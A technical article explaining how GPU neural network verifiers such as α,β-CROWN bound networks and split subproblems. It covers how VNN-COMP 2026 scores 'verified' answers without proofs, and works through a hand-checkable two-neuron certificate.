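# Making the "verified" answers of GPU neural network verifiers checkable

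## What a GPU verifier computes before it answers "verified"

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a desired property on every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tested. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof or for a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. Many of the strongest verifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once. One of them is α,β-CROWN, whose developers work mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank it first among thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

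When α,β-CROWN proves a property, it answers "verified". It may do hundreds of thousands of small computations to reach that answer, and it discards most of them as it runs. The evidence another program would need to check the answer depends on what those computations are.

### The network, the root box and the margin

A ReLU network alternates between affine layers and the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). An affine layer multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector. ReLU then replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. A neuron is active if its input z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive if z is negative, in which case it outputs zero. The network's only nonlinearity comes from the bend in each ReLU at z = 0.

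The root box is the full set of inputs for which someone claims the property, written as one interval per input coordinate. For an image classifier, it is typically the set of all images in which each pixel differs from a reference image by at most some small ε, and the property is that the predicted class stays the same. The margin function m(x) gives a single number that is positive exactly where the property holds. Here m(x) could be the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class, so a classifier with ten classes has nine margins to prove positive. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that such a specification can be added to the network as an extra output layer, which makes the margin itself a ReLU network with one output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for control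 problems, building m(x) from a controller, a model of the physical system and a function that should decrease at every time step.

"Verified" means that m(x) > 0 for every real-valued x in the root box when m is computed from the stored weights in exact arithmetic. A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, and its output can change slightly with the software library, the hardware or the order of summation. Ladner and colleagues note that even the competition's own reference runs produce finite-precision outputs that need not match the real arithmetic many verification algorithms assume. The verifier also computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, so rounding can push one of its bounds to the wrong side of the true value.

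### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

The exact minimum of m over the root box is hard to find because each neuron may be active or inactive and the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. Bound propagation instead computes a lower bound on the minimum. It replaces each ReLU with a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound and passes these through the layers.

Suppose the verifier already knows that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is just z, and if u ≤ 0, it is just zero. Only an unstable neuron, one with l < 0 < u, requires an approximation. Its upper line runs through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), which gives the formula

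u/(u − l) · (z − l).

The ReLU is convex, so the chord between two points on its graph lies on or above the graph between them. The lower line is αz, where α can be any value from 0 to 1. This line never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative.

For example, if l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is ¾(z + 1), which is ¾ too high at z = 0. A lower line with α = 0 is exact for negative z but 3 too low at the right end, while one with α = 1 is exact for positive z but 1 too low at the left end. Which choice helps more depends on the rest of the network, so α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step optimization that trains networks. Every α in the permitted range gives a valid bound, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser. A checker would have to confirm only that 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, and could ignore how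 the verifier chose α.

The lines come together in a backward pass, which Li and colleagues set out step by step. It starts at the output, where m is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs plus a constant. To get a lower bound, the verifier puts the lower line in place of each ReLU that has a positive weight and the upper line in place of each ReLU that has a negative weight. (Overestimating a quantity that one subtracts makes the result smaller.) This leaves a linear expression in the inputs of the last ReLU layer. Those inputs are an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier substitutes that function, a step that introduces no approximation. It then treats the next layer of ReLUs in the same way, and continues until only the network's own input x remains:

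m(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the box.

The verifier can compute the minimum of the right-hand side directly by setting each input with a positive coefficient to the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative coefficient to the upper end. For 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 6, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the minimum is −2 − 3 + 6 = 1. This is positive, so the property holds on the whole box. A negative result would be inconclusive, because loose lines can give a negative bound even when the true minimum is positive.

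A simpler method pushes intervals forward through the network, but it doesn't account for which quantities depend on the same input. When x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−2, 2], while in the backward pass the two terms cancel. According to Li and colleagues, the backward pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation, which is why a verifier can repeat it so often.

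### Where l and u come from

All the steps above need intermediate bounds l and u on each neuron's input. For the first hidden layer, these follow directly from the root box, since an affine function takes its extreme values at corners that are easy to identify. For a deeper neuron, the verifier can treat the neuron's input z as the output of a smaller network and run the backward pass on it to get l, then run the same pass on −z to get u. The pass for layer three needs the bounds of layers one and two, so the recursion goes back to the root box. Li and colleagues call this recursion the simplest and tightest of several ways to obtain the bounds.

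Wang and colleagues tighten the bound further by also optimizing the intermediate bounds, each of which can have its own slopes and multipliers. For L layers of d neurons, the number of these variables grows in proportion to L²d², which is too many to optimize efficiently, so they let neurons in the same layer share variables, which reduces the growth to L²d. For some very small networks, they instead computed the intermediate bounds with Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver. A pair (l, u) can therefore come from quite different computations, and a reader cannot tell which from the two numbers alone.

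An interval that is too narrow can invalidate everything computed from it, while one that is too wide only loosens the result. Suppose again that z really ranges from −1 to 3, but the verifier has recorded u = 2. The chord becomes ⅔(z + 1), which at z = 3 equals 2⅔, below the true ReLU output of 3. Wherever the backward pass subtracts this neuron, it subtracts too little, and the final bound comes out too high. If the recorded u were negative, the verifier would treat the neuron as always inactive and drop it from the calculation. The error also spreads to later layers through their own intermediate bounds.

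The mistake would not show up in the final arithmetic. One hypothesis of Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that l ≤ z ≤ u, so a program that takes l and u as given and recomputes only the last backward pass confirms only that the leaf is proved if the intermediate bounds are right.

### Bound, discard, split

α,β-CROWN usually tries cheap methods first. In the pipeline that Li and colleagues describe for control problems, it begins with a gradient-based search for a counterexample and then makes one attempt to bound the whole root box. Many problems end there. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, a documentation page for the company's MATLAB interface to the tool, includes a run on 20 images of handwritten digits with no further steps allowed: 4 came out verified, 13 violated and 3 unproven.

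For problems like the last three, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It keeps a list of open subproblems, initially just the root box. It takes some subproblems from the list and computes a lower bound on m for each. If the bound is positive, the subproblem is proved and the verifier closes it. Otherwise, the verifier splits the subproblem in two and puts the halves back on the list. Smaller subproblems have tighter linear bounds, so the verifier can close many of the halves soon afterwards. A leaf is a subproblem that the verifier closed without splitting.

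The loop ends with "verified" when the list is empty. It can also end because the verifier has found a counterexample or run out of time or memory. In the pseudocode of Wang and colleagues, a subproblem counts as proved once its lower bound is at least zero, but Li and colleagues require m(x) > 0, which a lower bound of exactly zero does not establish. A checker would have to settle this difference.

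A verifier is sound if it answers "verified" only when the property holds, and complete if, given unlimited time, it settles every problem. A single pass of bound propagation is sound but incomplete. Wang and colleagues prove that branch-and-bound with their method is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. It is sound because each leaf's bound is valid on that leaf and the leaves together make up the root box, so the smallest of the bounds is valid on the whole box. For completeness, they consider the extreme case in which the verifier has split all N unstable neurons. There are then at most 2^N subproblems, the network is linear on each, and the method can find each exact minimum. They add that in practice most runs finish or time out long before that.

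Their paper calls soundness trivial, which is true of the mathematical procedure. But the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a program that implements the procedure correctly, so it doesn't guarantee that the floating-point code running on the GPU is sound.

### Cutting an input or fixing a neuron

A split can act on the input or on a neuron. An input split divides the box in two by cutting one input's interval, usually at the midpoint. The simplest rule cuts the longest interval. A common alternative multiplies each interval's length by the size of that input's coefficient in a·x + c and cuts the one with the largest product, since that input lowers the bound the most. Neither rule affects soundness. Coverage, the condition that every input in the root box falls into at least one leaf, requires only that the two halves meet. They do so even if the midpoint is badly rounded, as long as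 both halves use the same stored number.

A neuron split fixes one unstable neuron as active in one subproblem (z ≥ 0) and as inactive in the other (z < 0). The neuron's ReLU is linear in each half, so it no longer needs to be approximated. Suppose the earlier neuron's input z is the network input x, with range [−1, 3]. An input split at the midpoint leaves an unstable neuron on [−1, 1], whose upper line still overshoots the ReLU by up to ½, while a neuron split at zero leaves no error on either side. However, one input split can tighten the bounds of many neurons at once. Input splitting suits problems with few inputs, such as the state of a small physical system, but halving the range of one pixel among thousands seldom helps much. MathWorks lists input splitting as an option that is off by default, and the normal mode splits unstable neurons.

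Splitting on a hidden neuron adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, and the part of the root box that satisfies it is generally not a box. Plain bound propagation can use the fact that the neuron is now linear, but it still minimizes over the entire box, including inputs that violate the condition. In a small example from Wang and colleagues, x and y lie between −1 and 1. The older methods can bound x + y by [−2, 2], but they cannot account for a condition such as x − y ≥ 0 imposed by a split elsewhere.

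The β in the tool's name is a non-negative multiplier assigned to each split constraint. During the backward pass, it adds a penalty to the expression. The penalty raises the expression at inputs that violate the constraint and never raises it at inputs that satisfy it, which can move the minimum over the box closer to the minimum over the actual subproblem. As with α, every permitted value (here, any β ≥ 0) gives a valid lower bound, and β = 0 reduces to plain bound propagation. If no input satisfies all the splits, β can in principle raise the lower bound without limit, and the verifier discards the empty subproblem as it would any other with a positive bound.

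On a small image classifier that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark, an earlier GPU verifier that ignored the split conditions took 695 seconds per property on average and timed out on 17% of properties. Their method took 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. Part of the improvement came from a newer rule for choosing splits. With an older rule, their method took 226 seconds and timed out on 6%.

### Thousands of subproblems at a time

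All subproblems in a run share the same network weights and differ only in their boxes, splits and values of α, β, l and u. A GPU can therefore bound a batch of them with the same sequence of matrix operations, much as it evaluates a batch of images. Li and colleagues mention processing tens of thousands of subproblems at once. Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 on one GPU with 24 GB of memory, but had to reduce the batch size to 8 for one residual network.

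On the benchmark network above, one CPU core processed an average of 7,886 branches per property in 249 seconds, while the GPU processed 208,018 in 118 seconds. The average was only 41 branches on another network in the same set. A complete record of the leaves could therefore range from a short table to a very large file, depending on the network.

The published algorithms keep no such record. Their lists hold only unproved subproblems. When a subproblem closes, the filtering step drops its split history, the α and β that produced the positive bound, and the bound itself. The search never returns to a closed subproblem, so it doesn't need this data, and GPU memory is scarce. For a property of the form "at least one of these conditions holds", the verifier also drops which condition it proved for that subproblem. The run ends with an empty list, which looks the same whether the verifier closed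 every subproblem correctly or lost one through a programming error.

### Intermediate bounds after a split

A checker must account for whether the verifier recomputes l and u after each split or keeps the values from the root. In the experiments with neuron splits that Wang and colleagues describe in their appendix, the program computed intermediate bounds once, at the root, and after each split updated them only for the split neuron. The code could also recompute all of them, but that took too much computation. For most of the networks they tried, processing many more subproblems with looser bounds worked better.

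Current documentation is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it for every run. According to *Bound Options*, a documentation page for auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, optimizing α and β improves only the last layer's bounds by default. But other auto_LiRPA documentation describes options to supply reference bounds, compute new ones and keep the tighter of the two, or to recompute bounds only for unstable neurons. *Clip and Verify*, a slide presentation by the α,β-CROWN Team, still lists tightening intermediate bounds efficiently as something leading verifiers struggle with, and proposes clipping the input domain as part of the solution.

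Input splits appear to work differently, with the program computing new values of l and u for each smaller box. Li and colleagues run bound propagation again on every smaller box and cite the increase in stable neurons as a benefit. They don't explicitly say that they recompute l and u, but a neuron can become stable only if they do.

Both policies are sound. Every input in a subproblem is also in the root box, so an interval that holds at the root holds in every subproblem. But the policies require different work from a checker. If the verifier keeps the root values, the checker can validate one table of intermediate bounds and apply it to every leaf, though an error in that table would affect all of them. If the verifier recomputes the values, each leaf needs its own justification. Bounds that depend on a leaf's splits hold only inside that leaf, so the checker must not reuse them for another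 leaf.

### Certificates and checkers

A certificate is the exported evidence for one "verified" answer: the splits and the data that justify each leaf. A checker is a separate, smaller program that reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it. It can be much simpler than the verifier because it does not search. Wang and colleagues ran 20 rounds of optimization to find good values of α and β. A checker can take the final values and the intermediate bounds from the certificate and recompute the leaf's bound once. This is called replay here. The checker does not need a GPU or the rule that chose the splits.

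Not every program that reads a certificate does this much. TorchLean's *Verification*, part of the documentation for a verification library for the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes between checks that recompute a result and compare it, and weaker checks that look only at the structure of an imported file and so can accept a file with a false bound.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean that the property holds. Without a certificate, it includes the entire verifier, the PyTorch and CUDA software underneath, the GPU and, on some benchmarks, Gurobi. A checker replaces most of this with its own code and arithmetic, plus the routines that read the network file and translate the property into m(x). It may still assume that some of the data is correct. For example, TorchLean's *α/β-CROWN certificate step function (graph dialect)* compares the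 active and inactive phases in a certificate with interval bounds on the neurons' inputs, and the accompanying theorem assumes those bounds are correct. A wrong interval would then go undetected, for the same reason that a wrong u did above.

Any system that claims to make "verified" checkable must show that the leaves cover the problem and that each leaf's bound is sound. The leaves cover the problem if, for every margin the property requires, every input in the root box belongs to some leaf. A leaf's bound is sound if the positive number in the certificate lies below m(x) throughout the leaf, despite rounding, and the intermediate bounds are themselves justified.

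## How the 2026 verification competition treats a verified answer

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Developers submit their tools, and the organizers run them on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 instances, grouped into 24 benchmarks, and an extended track had 245.

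A tool that returns "violated" must also submit a file with the input that breaks the property, while a tool that returns "verified" submits only that answer. The competition has standard file formats for networks, properties and counterexamples, but none for proofs. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the teams behind α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT (George Mason University) and PyRAT (the French research institute CEA-List) describe their tools without mentioning evidence that accompanies a "verified" answer. NeuralSAT's developers have published work on proof trees exported by modified verifiers, and TorchLean can read leaf boxes exported from α,β-CROWN, but the competition doesn't require either export.

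### Ten points or minus 150

A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scores zero. The organizers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The points per instance were the same in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*) and 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

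To apply this scale, the organizers need to know which answers are correct, and for most instances they don't. When tools disagree, the organizers require a valid counterexample from the tool that answered "violated". If it supplied one, its answer counts as correct and every "verified" on that instance counts as incorrect. Otherwise the "verified" answers are accepted.

The rule makes sense because a single input can refute a claim about all inputs, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. But a false "verified" loses 150 points only if some tool finds a valid counterexample in time. Otherwise it earns 10 points, as a sound proof would. A tool that cannot settle an instance therefore gains points on average by guessing "verified" whenever the chance of exposure is below 1 in 16, since 15 successful guesses earn the 150 points that one failure loses.

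One entrant openly gives "verified" answers without a proof. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples inputs and then uses optimization to push the network's outputs as high and as low as it can. It answers "verified" if the range it finds contains no violation, but that range can be narrower than the true one, so a violation may lie just outside it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organizers accepted 204 of them, which earned the same credit as proved answers, and the tool received only two penalties. On a benchmark called LinearizeNN, SobolBox verified 59 of 60 properties and shared the top score with eight other tools that also verified 59, so its answers there are probably true.

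### When a counterexample counts

The penalty for a false "verified" depends on what the organizers accept as a counterexample, and they changed this test in 2026. They take only the input from the tool's file and compute the output themselves with ONNX Runtime, a program for running stored networks. Because of rounding, this output can differ slightly from the one the tool computed. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the property's constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance.

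That tolerance changed the problem. Suppose the root box is the interval from 0 to 1 and the margin is m(x) = 1.00005 − x. The margin is smallest at x = 1, where it is 0.00005, so the property holds and "verified" is correct. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 1.0001 also counts as part of the box, and the margin there is −0.00005. One tool could then prove the original property while another returned a counterexample to the relaxed one, and the organizers could have had to accept both.

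In 2026 a counterexample's input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. If the reference output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is "correct", and any "verified" answer on that instance is incorrect. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within 0.0001, the counterexample is classed separately as "correct with tolerance". The tool that found it still gets full points, but the organizers don't penalize other tools because of it. In the example above, x = 1.0001 would now fail, while x = 1 would be "correct with tolerance". A "verified" answer and a counterexample that contradicts it could therefore still earn 10 points each, although the organizers would no longer treat the property as refuted.

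For the reference run, the organizers fixed the versions of ONNX Runtime (1.26.0), the ONNX format library and Python, and ran the networks on a CPU. This makes the verdicts repeatable but not exact, since the reference run rounds too. If the true margin at some input is slightly positive but the reference run computes a negative number, the verifier is penalized for a proof that is correct in real arithmetic. If the rounding goes the other way, a false "verified" can go unpenalized. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) makes the related point that a sound bound on a network's exact output need not hold for the output the deployed network computes.

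### Results of the main track

α,β-CROWN won both tracks. In the main track it scored 2,344 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. The table lists the tools in order of their final rank, with the answers the organizers accepted and the penalties they imposed.

| Tool | "Verified", accepted | "Violated", accepted | Penalties | Benchmarks with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
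| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | – |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | – |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | – |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | – |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | Dist Shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
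| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | cGAN |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 17 benchmarks |

The penalties are a poor measure of soundness because tools receive them for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as for wrong verdicts. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the tool's counterexample files, which would explain why the organizers accepted none of its "violated" answers. NeuralSAT's penalties are harder to interpret because some were for safeNLP instances that other tools had shown to be violated, where a false "verified" and a faulty counterexample file would have received the same 150-point penalty. The single penalty for α,β-CROWN is ambiguous in the same way, so it does not show that the tool gave a false "verified".

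The organizers accepted about 13,200 "verified" answers from the thirteen tools without requiring a proof for any of them. Vibecheck gave 1,947 of these answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding system from Anthropic, and describe it as "vibe-coded". It received no penalties, which counts in its favor, but someone who wants to rely on one of its "verified" answers has only this record, the agreement of other tools and the source code as evidence. If the answer came with a certificate, they could confirm it with a trusted checker, regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

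### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

Two benchmarks in the table come with known answers. SAT ReLU encodes 100 random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as small networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly.

SoundnessBench targets false "verified" answers more directly. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the competition version, which builds on the paper *SoundnessBench* (2024; journal version Zhou et al., 2025). The paper starts from the problem that ordinary benchmarks have no known answer for hard instances, which no existing verifier can prove and no attack can break. If a new verifier answers "verified" on such an instance, nobody can tell whether it is better than its rivals or wrong.

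The solution is to build networks that violate the property at inputs their designers know, but it is difficult to keep these inputs from being obvious. Verifiers usually look for counterexamples with a method such as projected gradient descent, which starts somewhere in the root box and repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. This search can miss a counterexample if the slopes elsewhere in the box lead away from it. Zhou and colleagues developed a training method that produces networks whose counterexamples are hidden from common attacks of this kind. If a verifier runs such an attack on one of these networks, finds nothing and then answers "verified", it must have made a mistake in its proof, and the designers can show this without another tool. Zhou and colleagues report that their benchmark of such networks exposed bugs in state-of-the-art verifiers.

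The 2026 version had two networks and 60 instances, only some of which contained hidden counterexamples. Five tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA and NeuralSAT) each verified 14 properties. α,β-CROWN also found 45 accepted counterexamples and received its one penalty on the remaining instance. It lost first place on its own team's benchmark because of that penalty, scoring 440 points to Vibecheck's 530. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and left seven instances unresolved. NeuralSAT found 13 counterexamples but received eight penalties and ended with −930 points.

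CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, found no counterexamples and received no penalties. It verified 14 instances and left the other 46 unsettled, which is what a sound verifier should do when its attack fails and its bounds are too loose.

The organizers do not appear to have scored tools against the known answers, even on these two benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues list scoring against known answers among the ideas they will explore for future competitions. Under the ordinary rule, a tool could have kept its 10 points for answering "verified" on an instance with a hidden counterexample if no entrant found the counterexample.

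Another approach is to derive the correct answer mathematically from the way the network is built. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* presents a framework for generating test instances whose answers are known this way. Testing popular verifiers on them revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error.

### Agreement between tools

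Testing and comparison find real errors, and they work on any verifier without changes to its code. On ACAS Xu, a set of 186 instances about networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, five tools each verified 139 properties. The tools use different methods. For example, nnenum computes the set of outputs a network can reach and runs on a CPU, while α,β-CROWN runs bound propagation on a GPU. A wrong answer would go unnoticed only if all five tools gave it.

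Competing teams also have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. Brix and colleagues credit the α,β-CROWN team with finding that the 2024 competition version of another verifier, Marabou, was unsound on a benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers more complex in structure than plain ReLU networks). Marabou passed these problems to Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed on instances that should have had one.

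ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, also tests the intermediate steps. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the network's intermediate values with the bounds the verifier computed. If a neuron's input reaches 3 when the recorded upper bound is 2, the bound is wrong, even if the final answer is right. A sample that stays within the bounds proves much less, because the extreme value may occur at an input nobody tried.

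Comparing tools' answers helps least on the hardest instances, where fewer tools answer. One benchmark consists of image classifiers that need especially large amounts of computation to verify. On two of its instances, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to answer, returning "verified" after 481 and 298 seconds. The other tools found no counterexample, but on problems this difficult that is weak evidence that the results are correct.

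On the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, ACT answered "verified" on all 200 instances, α,β-CROWN on 123, and Vibecheck on 111. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received 100 points for the benchmark and α,β-CROWN 61.5. The competition had no way to determine whether ACT's 200 answers were sound. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but on CIFAR100, a benchmark of more conventional image classifiers, it verified only 35 properties against 127 for α,β-CROWN. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed almost every instance with a counterexample that a strong gradient attack could find, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. For CIFAR100, they deliberately kept about 18% of instances with known adversarial examples.

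Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share software. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA, the same bound-computing library as α,β-CROWN, so an error there could affect both. Six of the thirteen tools' descriptions mention Gurobi, two of them as an option. The files that state the properties are another possible source of error. The older version of their format, VNN-LIB, had no precise syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed subtly. A verifier that misreads the file can correctly prove the wrong property. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers, but tools still fell back on the old version for anything they did not support.

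Ladner and colleagues plan to evaluate soundness more rigorously, and a longer-term goal is to require solvers to produce "UNSAT proofs", which show that no counterexample exists. They set no date and propose no format. The organizers already have a common file format for counterexamples and a reference program that checks them. "Verified" answers would need both too, and the checker would have to handle leaves from very different verifiers, possibly hundreds of thousands for a single instance.

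## A two-neuron network certified by hand

A standard for "verified" answers would have to fix what a certificate contains. For a network with two hidden neurons, a complete certificate fits on a page, and a reader can check it by hand. Let the margin be

m(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(2x)

and let the root box be the interval [−1, 1]. The first neuron has the input z₁ = x and the second has the input z₂ = 2x. For negative x both neurons output zero. For positive x the second outputs twice as much as the first, and the factor 0.5 makes the two terms cancel. The margin is therefore 0.25 on the whole box, and the property m(x) > 0 plainly holds. Bound propagation still cannot prove it in one pass.

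### One pass over the root box

The root box gives −1 ≤ z₁ ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ z₂ ≤ 2, so both neurons are unstable. ReLU(x) has a positive weight in m, so the backward pass puts the lower line αx in its place. ReLU(2x) has the weight −0.5 and gets its upper line, which runs through (−2, 0) and (2, 2). That line is 0.5·z₂ + 1, or x + 1. The result is

m(x) ≥ 0.25 + αx − 0.5(x + 1) = −0.25 + (α − 0.5)x.

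With α = 0.5 the terms in x vanish and the bound is −0.25. Any other slope leaves a multiple of x that is negative at one end of the box, so α = 0.5 is the best choice. With α = 0 or α = 1 the bound drops to −0.75.

The relaxation loses precision because it treats the neurons separately. At x = 0 both ReLUs output 0, but the upper line allows the second one to output 1. The relaxation therefore admits a point with x = 0 and outputs 0 and 1, where the margin would be −0.25, although no input produces those outputs. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the best α and β give exactly the minimum that a linear-programming solver would find for the same relaxation, so better optimization would not remove this point and the verifier has to split.

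### Four leaves

Suppose the verifier splits the first neuron and keeps the root's intermediate bounds for the second. Where x ≥ 0, the first ReLU is exactly x, and the expression becomes 0.25 + x − 0.5(x + 1) = −0.25 + 0.5x. Its minimum over the inputs with x ≥ 0 is still −0.25, at x = 0. In the other half, the expression is −0.25 − 0.5x, and its minimum is also −0.25. The first split does not improve the bound, so the verifier splits the second neuron in both halves. No ReLU then needs a relaxation, so the margin is a linear expression in each of the four leaves.

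| Leaf | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Expression | Minimum over [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | active, x ≥ 0 | active, 2x ≥ 0 | 0.25 + x − x | 0.25 |
| B | inactive, x ≤ 0 | inactive, 2x ≤ 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | active, x ≥ 0 | inactive, 2x ≤ 0 | 0.25 + x | −0.75 |
| D | inactive, x ≤ 0 | active, 2x ≥ 0 | 0.25 − x | −0.75 |

Leaves A and B are proved. C and D have worse bounds than the root had before any split, even though the only input in either leaf is x = 0, where the expression is 0.25. Plain bound propagation still minimizes over the whole box, so splitting a neuron may not tighten the bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying feedback systems controlled by neural networks, also notes this.

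The multiplier β fixes this. Every input in leaf C satisfies x ≥ 0, so the verifier may subtract βx from the expression for any β ≥ 0. This gives 0.25 + x − βx, which is 0.25 when β = 1. In leaf D the condition is x ≤ 0, so the verifier may add βx instead, and 0.25 − x + βx is again 0.25 when β = 1. The conditions on the second neuron don't help in either leaf, so their multipliers stay at zero. All four leaves now have the bound 0.25, which is the true minimum of m.

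### Why every non-negative β gives a valid bound

Let h(x) be a linear expression that lies at or below m(x) throughout a leaf, and let z(x) ≥ 0 be one of the leaf's split conditions. Take any input x′ in the leaf and any β ≥ 0. Then

min over the box of [h(x) − βz(x)] ≤ h(x′) − βz(x′) ≤ h(x′) ≤ m(x′).

The first step holds because x′ lies in the box, and the minimum over the box cannot exceed the value at any point in it. The second holds because βz(x′) is a product of two non-negative numbers. The third holds by the assumption about h. For a condition z(x) ≤ 0, the penalty is +βz(x) and the argument is the same. A leaf with several splits gets one such term per split.

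The left-hand side is a number that the checker can compute, and the right-hand side is the margin at an arbitrary input of the leaf. Choosing β to make the left-hand side as large as possible gives

max over β ≥ 0 of {min over the box of [h(x) − βz(x)]} ≤ min over the leaf of h(x).

This inequality is called weak duality. The maximum matters because the verifier needs a positive number, but the chain above holds for each β separately.

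In leaf C the slope after the penalty is 1 − β, so the minimum over the box is 0.25 − |1 − β|. With β = 0.9 the expression is 0.25 + 0.1x, whose minimum is 0.15, at x = −1. This bound is weaker than the 0.25 obtained with β = 1, but it still proves the property on the leaf, as does any β strictly between 0.75 and 1.25. With β = 0.7 the replay gives −0.05, so the checker rejects the leaf even though the property holds there. The verifier then has to supply a better β or split further, but the checker has not accepted a false claim.

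The optimizer may stop short of the best value. Wang and colleagues ran 20 steps of Adam, a common gradient method, with a step size for β that started at 0.05 and shrank by 2% at each step. In leaf C the bound rises at a constant rate until β reaches 1, so Adam moves β by the full step size each time until then. Starting from zero, β would reach about 0.83 after 20 steps, giving a bound of about 0.08.

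None of this requires trust in the program that found β. If a wrong gradient or a rounding error on the GPU changes β, the checker computes the bound that the changed β gives. The same holds for α. When the verifier also optimizes the intermediate bounds, the problem is no longer concave, and gradient ascent may settle on a poor solution. Wang and colleagues note that the bound is still sound, because every permitted setting is valid.

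Nobody has to trust the verifier's bound if the checker recomputes it. *TorchLean* (2026), the paper that presents the Lean library, allows a certificate to state a looser bound than the recomputed one, but not a stronger one unless the checker can prove it separately. With β = 0.9 in leaf C, a stated bound of 0.1 would pass and one of 0.2 would fail, even though the true minimum is 0.25.

### Penalties in deeper networks

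In the example, both split conditions are linear in x. In a deeper network, the input z of a neuron in the fifth layer depends on x through four layers of ReLUs, so the checker cannot subtract βz as a linear function of x. Instead, it adds the penalty during the backward pass, when the expression is linear in the inputs to that layer's neurons. The penalty then changes only the coefficient of z, and the checker propagates the expression through the remaining layers as usual.

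If the row vector a holds the coefficients of a layer's ReLU outputs, Wang and colleagues compute the coefficients one layer further back as

a′ = (aD + βS)W.

W is the layer's weight matrix. D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the line that replaces each ReLU (1 for an active neuron, 0 for an inactive one). S is also diagonal, with −1 for a neuron split as active, +1 for a neuron split as inactive, and 0 for an unsplit neuron. The constants from the biases and the upper lines accumulate separately. In leaf C, a = (1, −0.5), D has diagonal entries 1 and 0, and βS = (−1, 0), so aD + βS = (0, 0). Multiplying by the weights 1 and 2 leaves no term in x, only the constant 0.25.

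Penalties from later layers can change the sign of an unstable neuron's coefficient, which determines whether the proof uses the lower or the upper line. A checker therefore has to recompute the signs when it replays each leaf. If it reused the signs from the root's pass, it could use an upper line where the proof needs a lower one.

### β as a dual variable

The minimum over leaf C is the solution of a linear program, which minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints. Here the program is to minimize 0.25 + x subject to x ≤ 1, −x ≤ 1, −x ≤ 0 and 2x ≤ 0. The first two constraints come from the box and the last two from the splits. Every linear program has a dual, which chooses a non-negative multiplier for each constraint so that the sum of the multiplied constraints gives the best possible bound. Wang and colleagues show that β consists of the multipliers, or dual variables, of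 the split constraints.

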